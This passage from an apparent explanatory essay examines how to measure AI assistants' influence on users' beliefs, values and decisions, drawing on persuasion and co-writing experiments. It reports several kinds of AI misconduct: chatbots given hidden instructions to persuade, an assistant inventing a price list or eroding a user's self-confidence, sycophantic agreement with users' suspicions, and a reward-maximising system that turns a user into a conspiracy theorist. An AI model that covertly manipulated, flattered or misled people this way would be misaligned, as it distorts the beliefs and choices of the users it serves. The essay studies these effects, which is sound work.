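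The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The comparison favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people had last seen a mention days or weeks before. In a side experiment on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media moved views by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later. So the tenfold difference is probably partly due to fading, as well as to passing remarks having a weaker effect.

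Some people seem to have noticed. Those with the secretly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Weight of advice leaves out how often people see the advice, and advice they don't see has no effect on their beliefs. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only 20% with a ten-character code and an eight-second limit.

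### Better ratings, same donations

People can also think highly of advice without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The prize would be split as the winner had chosen. Participants discussed the decision with an AI chatbot or another participant, or decided without advice. Nobody told the advisers to argue for either side.

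People rated the AI as considerably more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its results are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10 compared with no advice.

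The AI and human advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. But when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. This matters for Pradhan and colleagues' method because the side a model picks when it has to choose may differ from the position it takes in a conversation.

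The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. Weight of advice can't be calculated when an adviser recommends exactly the amount the person already had in mind, because the gap between the first estimate and the advice is zero. The reassurance may still have had an effect if the person would otherwise have changed their mind.

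## Where the comparison with motion fails

Weight of advice treats a belief like an arm that two parties push. The measure requires a first estimate that the person reached alone, advice that comes from outside, and a goal that stays the same. A conversation with an assistant can change all three. It can also change how firmly the person holds the estimate, perhaps without the person feeling any influence. Unlike a push, a good argument may justify adopting the advice completely.

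### Where the first estimate comes from

Suppose the person considering a job in another city asks an assistant what to compare, and it suggests salary, rent and commuting time. If a researcher then asks the person for a first estimate of how good the move would be, that estimate already depends on the assistant's list, which leaves out the friends the person would lose.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had an assistant that suggested how to continue, with hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media. People with the supportive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Afterwards,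 45% of those who used the supportive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

The suggestions moved the text and the writer's attitude in the same direction. An observer who found that a post matched its writer's opinion could therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant had made no difference.

The assistant also shifted people's memories of their earlier opinions, by 14% of a standard deviation. Jakesch and colleagues asked about those opinions only after the task, because people who have already stated a view may feel committed to it. A shift in memory makes the assistant's influence look smaller than it was. If the person in the train pass example later remembers guessing 110 euros instead of 100, the calculated weight is (140 − 110)/(200 − 110), or 0.33, instead of 0.4.

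In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people who had just written with such an assistant and analysing 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what to say. Writers then stopped looking for ideas and judged whether they agreed with the suggested one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Writers could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas they saw.

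Even rejected suggestions affected the text. Two participants disliked what the assistant proposed and wrote about the same topic to argue against it. Anyone relying on a log of accepted words would credit those passages entirely to the participants. Across the 1,291 sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that judging suggestions took up time they would otherwise have spent deciding what to write themselves.

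Robots also affect the input they receive. Players in Aronson and Short's study steered differently once they knew how the machine would help. But an experimenter can tell a person which cup to fetch, so the robot does not influence the choice of goal. Nobody can assign a sincere opinion this way, because a person told to argue for a policy may believe the opposite.

Random assignment can still restore part of what is missing. If chance decides who gets the supportive assistant, the groups would have held about the same opinions without it, so the gap between 45% and 35% is a fair estimate of its average effect. The gap does not show who changed their mind, because ten people in a hundred may have moved toward the assistant's side, or fifteen may have moved toward it and five away. Random assignment also cannot remove the influence of assistants people used before the experiment. If everyone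 in the control group has used one for years, the experiment measures the effect of one more session.

Researchers can also record opinions before the assistant appears. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people. In the second, the researchers measured attitudes weeks before the writing task. People who then wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its side, and the control group did not. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people rated a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph before an AI wrote one for them to edit. Readers then rated both paragraphs without knowing which was which.

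One early measurement is not enough if the person keeps interacting with the AI. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. They did 150 trials alone, and then 300 in which they answered, saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed. Contact with the AI also made people's judgements more biased, so the switching rate does not capture the AI's full share of control. It misses any bias that earlier trials had already introduced into a person's first answer.

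### A reason is not a push

If the motor determines a steering wheel's position whatever the driver does, the driver has no influence. A weight of advice of 1 does not mean that the person has no influence. Suppose the person guesses that a monthly pass is 100 euros, and the assistant shows them the transport company's price list, which says 200. They should adopt the new figure. In doing so, they use their own judgement about what counts as evidence, and they would have ignored an unsupported number.

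Now suppose that the pass really costs 100 euros and the assistant has made up the price list. The person again moves from 100 to 200 and the weight is again 1, but this time the list has created an error of 100 euros instead of removing one. An experiment that matched true and false content for how far it moved people would, by design, find no difference in weight. Telling the two kinds of content apart would require another measure, such as how accurate people ended up or whether they changed their minds again on seeing the source.

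The best reply is that arguments often do work like pushes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion trials, the number of claims predicted how far people's attitudes moved better than the number of accurate claims did. In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people wrote about standardised testing, and an assistant's suggestions in favour of it moved their attitudes by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The assistant's arguments had a weaker effect on another group, who read them as a fixed list before writing. If only the content of the arguments mattered, the two groups should have moved about equally. But people may have paid more attention to arguments that came up as they wrote, so the extra movement may still have come from thinking about them.

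Philosophers have tried to say what separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and their main accounts would send an observer to look for different things:

| Account | Influence is manipulative if | What an observer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without engaging the person's reasoning | Whether a worse argument would have worked as well |
| Trickery | It leads the person into a mistaken belief or an unfitting desire or emotion | Whether the content is false, or makes something seem more important than it is |
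| Pressure | It makes refusal unpleasant without going as far as a threat | What it would have cost the person to say no |
| Hidden influence | It depends on the person not noticing it | Whether it still works once the person knows |
| Carelessness | The influencer chooses a method because it works, whether or not it gives the person good reasons | How the influencer chose the method |

Each account fits some cases poorly. Soft music in a shop bypasses reasoning, but few people would call it manipulation. Someone who openly makes a friend feel guilty hides nothing and may say nothing false. When a salesperson lists only true advantages, applying the trickery account requires judging how much weight each advantage deserved.

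The biased writing suggestions are a mixed case too. They look manipulative on the carelessness account, because the hidden instructions determined which side the suggestions would favor before the writer started. On the trickery account, they are manipulative only if a one-sided selection of plausible points misleads. The hidden-influence account seems to fit, because most people did not notice the bias, but the suggestions influenced people just as much when the researchers had warned them.

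None of the five accounts includes how far the person moved. A manipulative remark can shift someone by only 5 euros and an honest one by 100.

### Nothing to feel and nothing to release

A driver feels a motor pull at the steering wheel, and the pull stops when the driver switches the motor off. An assistant's influence on someone's views may be harder to notice. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions had been balanced and reasonable, only 30% of those whose views it contradicted and 10% of those whose views it supported said no. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues denied being influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Being able to reject suggestions made people feel in control, as it might for the coffee drinker with a hand on the stick.

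Closing the chat window does not undo a change of mind. A belief is more like the stabiliser of the 737 MAX, which stays where it is moved, than like a steering wheel. But the pilots could see their trim wheels turn, while someone whose belief has moved may have no reason to check it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift participants' moral judgements shifted them for two weeks. Participants found that chatbot about as likeable and convincing as one that chatted about something neutral.

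However, beliefs often drift back by themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, most of the shift in belief faded over several months. This is somewhat reassuring about opinions but less so about decisions, because a person who has signed the contract for the new job can't rely on a change of mind to undo it.

Some people do feel resistance. Three of the 19 writers, who disliked the assistant's opinions or style, experienced its suggestions mainly as an intrusion, and one typed fast so that none would appear. Such resistance alerts people to an assistant they disagree with, but it is least likely to alert those who half agree and accept one plausible sentence after another.

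### Loosening the person's grip

A driver resists a motor on the steering wheel with their arms, which the motor cannot weaken. When an assistant pushes against a person's belief, the resistance comes from the person's confidence in their own estimate, and the assistant can reduce that confidence by what it says.

Suppose the assistant in the train pass example adds that fares vary widely and that newcomers usually guess badly. The person now thinks their guess has a standard deviation of 40 euros instead of 20. Its variance rises from 400 to 1,600, while that of the advice stays at 600, and the weight on the advice rises from 0.4 to

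w = 1,600 / (1,600 + 600) = 0.73

The person settles on 173 euros instead of 140, although the assistant still recommends 200. The formula treats the higher weight as the person's own choice.

An assistant can also seem more reliable than it is. One writer told Bhat and colleagues about reading the first few suggestions to the end, then starting to believe in the assistant and accepting sentences without finishing them. To this writer, the polished style had sounded like someone who knew the subject. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 15% of the people whose views the assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence an AI adviser expressed and stayed there when they later made decisions without the adviser.

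A driver may also relax their grip because the car usually steers well, so this problem arises with robots too. A better objection is that people are often overconfident. Making Douer and Meyer's less accurate students doubt their eyesight, so that they overruled the better classifier less often, would have helped them.

Whether the doubt helps depends on how accurate the person's guess really was. The table shows the typical error of the final estimate in the train pass example, assuming the advice is as reliable as it seems and the errors are independent.

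| True standard deviation of the person's guess | Typical error at a weight of 0.4 | Typical error at a weight of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 15.5 euros | 18.6 euros |
| 40 euros | 25.9 euros | 20.9 euros |

Whether the assistant's remark made the person more or less accurate depends on whether they were overconfident in their guess or right to trust it. To find out, a researcher has to ask how confident the person is before and after the conversation and compare both answers with how often the person is right. This works for judgements people can make many times, such as those about train fares or coloured dots, but not for whether they would be happy in another city, because nobody moves often enough to provide a track record.

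### When the goal moves

Suppose a robot arm can fetch either a cup of coffee on the left or a cup of tea on the right. Of the 100 people who use it, 50 want the coffee and 50 want the tea. Before anyone touches the control stick, the assistant that runs the arm praises the coffee, and 40 of the tea drinkers change their minds. The arm then brings everyone the cup they ask for.

| Measure | Result |
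|---|---|
| People who get the cup they ask for | 100 of 100 |
| Overrides | 0 |
| Individual power, with both cups as possible goals | 1 bit, as before the conversation |
| Success when an experimenter names the cup after the conversation | 100% |
| People who get the cup they wanted at first | 60 of 100 |
| Information that the first wish gives about the cup fetched | 0.11 bits, down from 1 bit |
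| People who get coffee if the assistant praises tea instead, with the same effect | 10 of 100, down from 90 |

The first four rows use the goal after the conversation, and the person gets full credit. The last three depend on what people wanted beforehand, or on what they would have wanted if the assistant had said something else. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot also changed people's goals, but by visibly moving toward the other bottle.

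People can change their goal without losing control. If the tea is stale and the assistant says so, the same 40 people may switch and be glad they did, which would produce an identical table.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. They let a person's preferences change over time and call a system influential if they change differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100. Once he has seen such content he believes it, and rates more of it at +100. Counting inaction as 0, three rounds of conspiracy content come out as follows:

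| Whose judgement counts | Value of three rounds |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction from moment to moment therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three rounds ahead. If only his final opinion counts, planning one round ahead is enough. Using his first opinion protects him here, but if Bob had already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him believing them.

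Carroll and colleagues take another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that served only his original wish would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each can either lead to unwanted influence or prevent nearly all useful action. Which influence is acceptable can't be determined from the numbers alone, because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable, such as one where Bob at first dreads physiotherapy exercises and later values them.

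### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues measured such a change in people. They asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, one after another. In one, a stranger was deciding whether to move to another city for a better-paid job, but their partner liked where they lived. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to personal goals, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

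Participants wrote the first and third pieces of advice without AI. Before the second, three groups talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

| Group | Extra shift toward personal goals right after the conversation | Effect in standard deviations |
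|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

The shifts, measured relative to the control group on a questionnaire with a six-point scale, came mainly from higher ratings for achievement, power and similar values. People did not report caring much less about others. How highly they rated the assistant did not predict the size of their shifts.

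By the third dilemma, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared. This weakens the case for a lasting influence on values, but people usually consult an assistant just before deciding, and the shift was present at that point.

The cause of the shift is less certain than the shift itself. The conversations made the second task about four minutes longer, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused it. The control group also read AI text, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading, not the AI's total effect. The researchers did not score which option the advice favoured, so the study does not show that anyone advised the stranger differently. Still, if the same shift happened to the person with the job offer, they would start to care more about the salary and then get help with a decision that suited this new priority.

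### What could replace a share

If no percentage can divide a belief between two parties, an observer can still ask other questions, such as whether the assistant disclosed its position. Disclosure is easy to check in a transcript, and it lets people choose a different assistant. But it doesn't show how the assistant affected the person. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, and neither reduced the shift. General warnings may be too weak, and Williams-Ceci suggests testing ones that appear next to the biased suggestion.

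We could also ask the person later, with full information, whether they endorse the change. The delay gives a temporary shift in values time to wear off, and the information can reveal that a price list was false. The person who learns that the tea really was stale would presumably approve. But Bob would approve too, because the system has changed the standard by which he judges. Full information would help if he still cared about evidence in the same way, but not if the system had taught him to distrust every source that could correct him.

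Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test for such cases, which requires the system's behaviour to be at least as good as inaction under every preference the person could come to have. This rules out the conspiracy theories, because Bob's first self objects to them. It would also rule out the physiotherapy, and in many settings only inaction would pass.

Accuracy is the best criterion where there is a fact to check, because it immediately separates a true price list from a false one. But it doesn't measure control. A person who copies every number from a reliable assistant becomes very accurate without determining any of them. Accuracy also can't be used to decide whether to value a salary above a partner's wishes.

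### Scoring conversations for potential harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these criteria. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. For example, a patient who follows a doctor's advice is not disempowered if the advice serves what the patient cares about.

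A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly scored the potential for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Claude applied this rubric to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

| Type of potential | Example at the severe level |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
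| Distorted value judgements | The person systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The person hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common type, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The AI usually contributed by agreeing emphatically with what the person already suspected, and seldom by inventing facts. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

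The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a person acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may not come back to say so. Most people who adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, so asking whether they endorsed the change would have missed these cases.

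User satisfaction would also have been a poor guide. In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, positive ratings were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential and in those where people had visibly adopted false beliefs. They were less common than average where people had acted against their values, often because those people already regretted it.

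The scores are rough. Over 95% of Claude's labels were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". An initial filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted.

The larger limit is that the rubric rates the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A busy person who asks for a finished message, agrees with every word and sends it can score the same as someone who sends words they don't mean. The rubric can also miss influence that isn't visible in the transcript. It assigns "none" for value judgements when the AI offers several perspectives and helps people clarify their own values. The thinking partners in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had instructions to do roughly that, so their conversations would presumably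 have scored "none", even though people's priorities changed.
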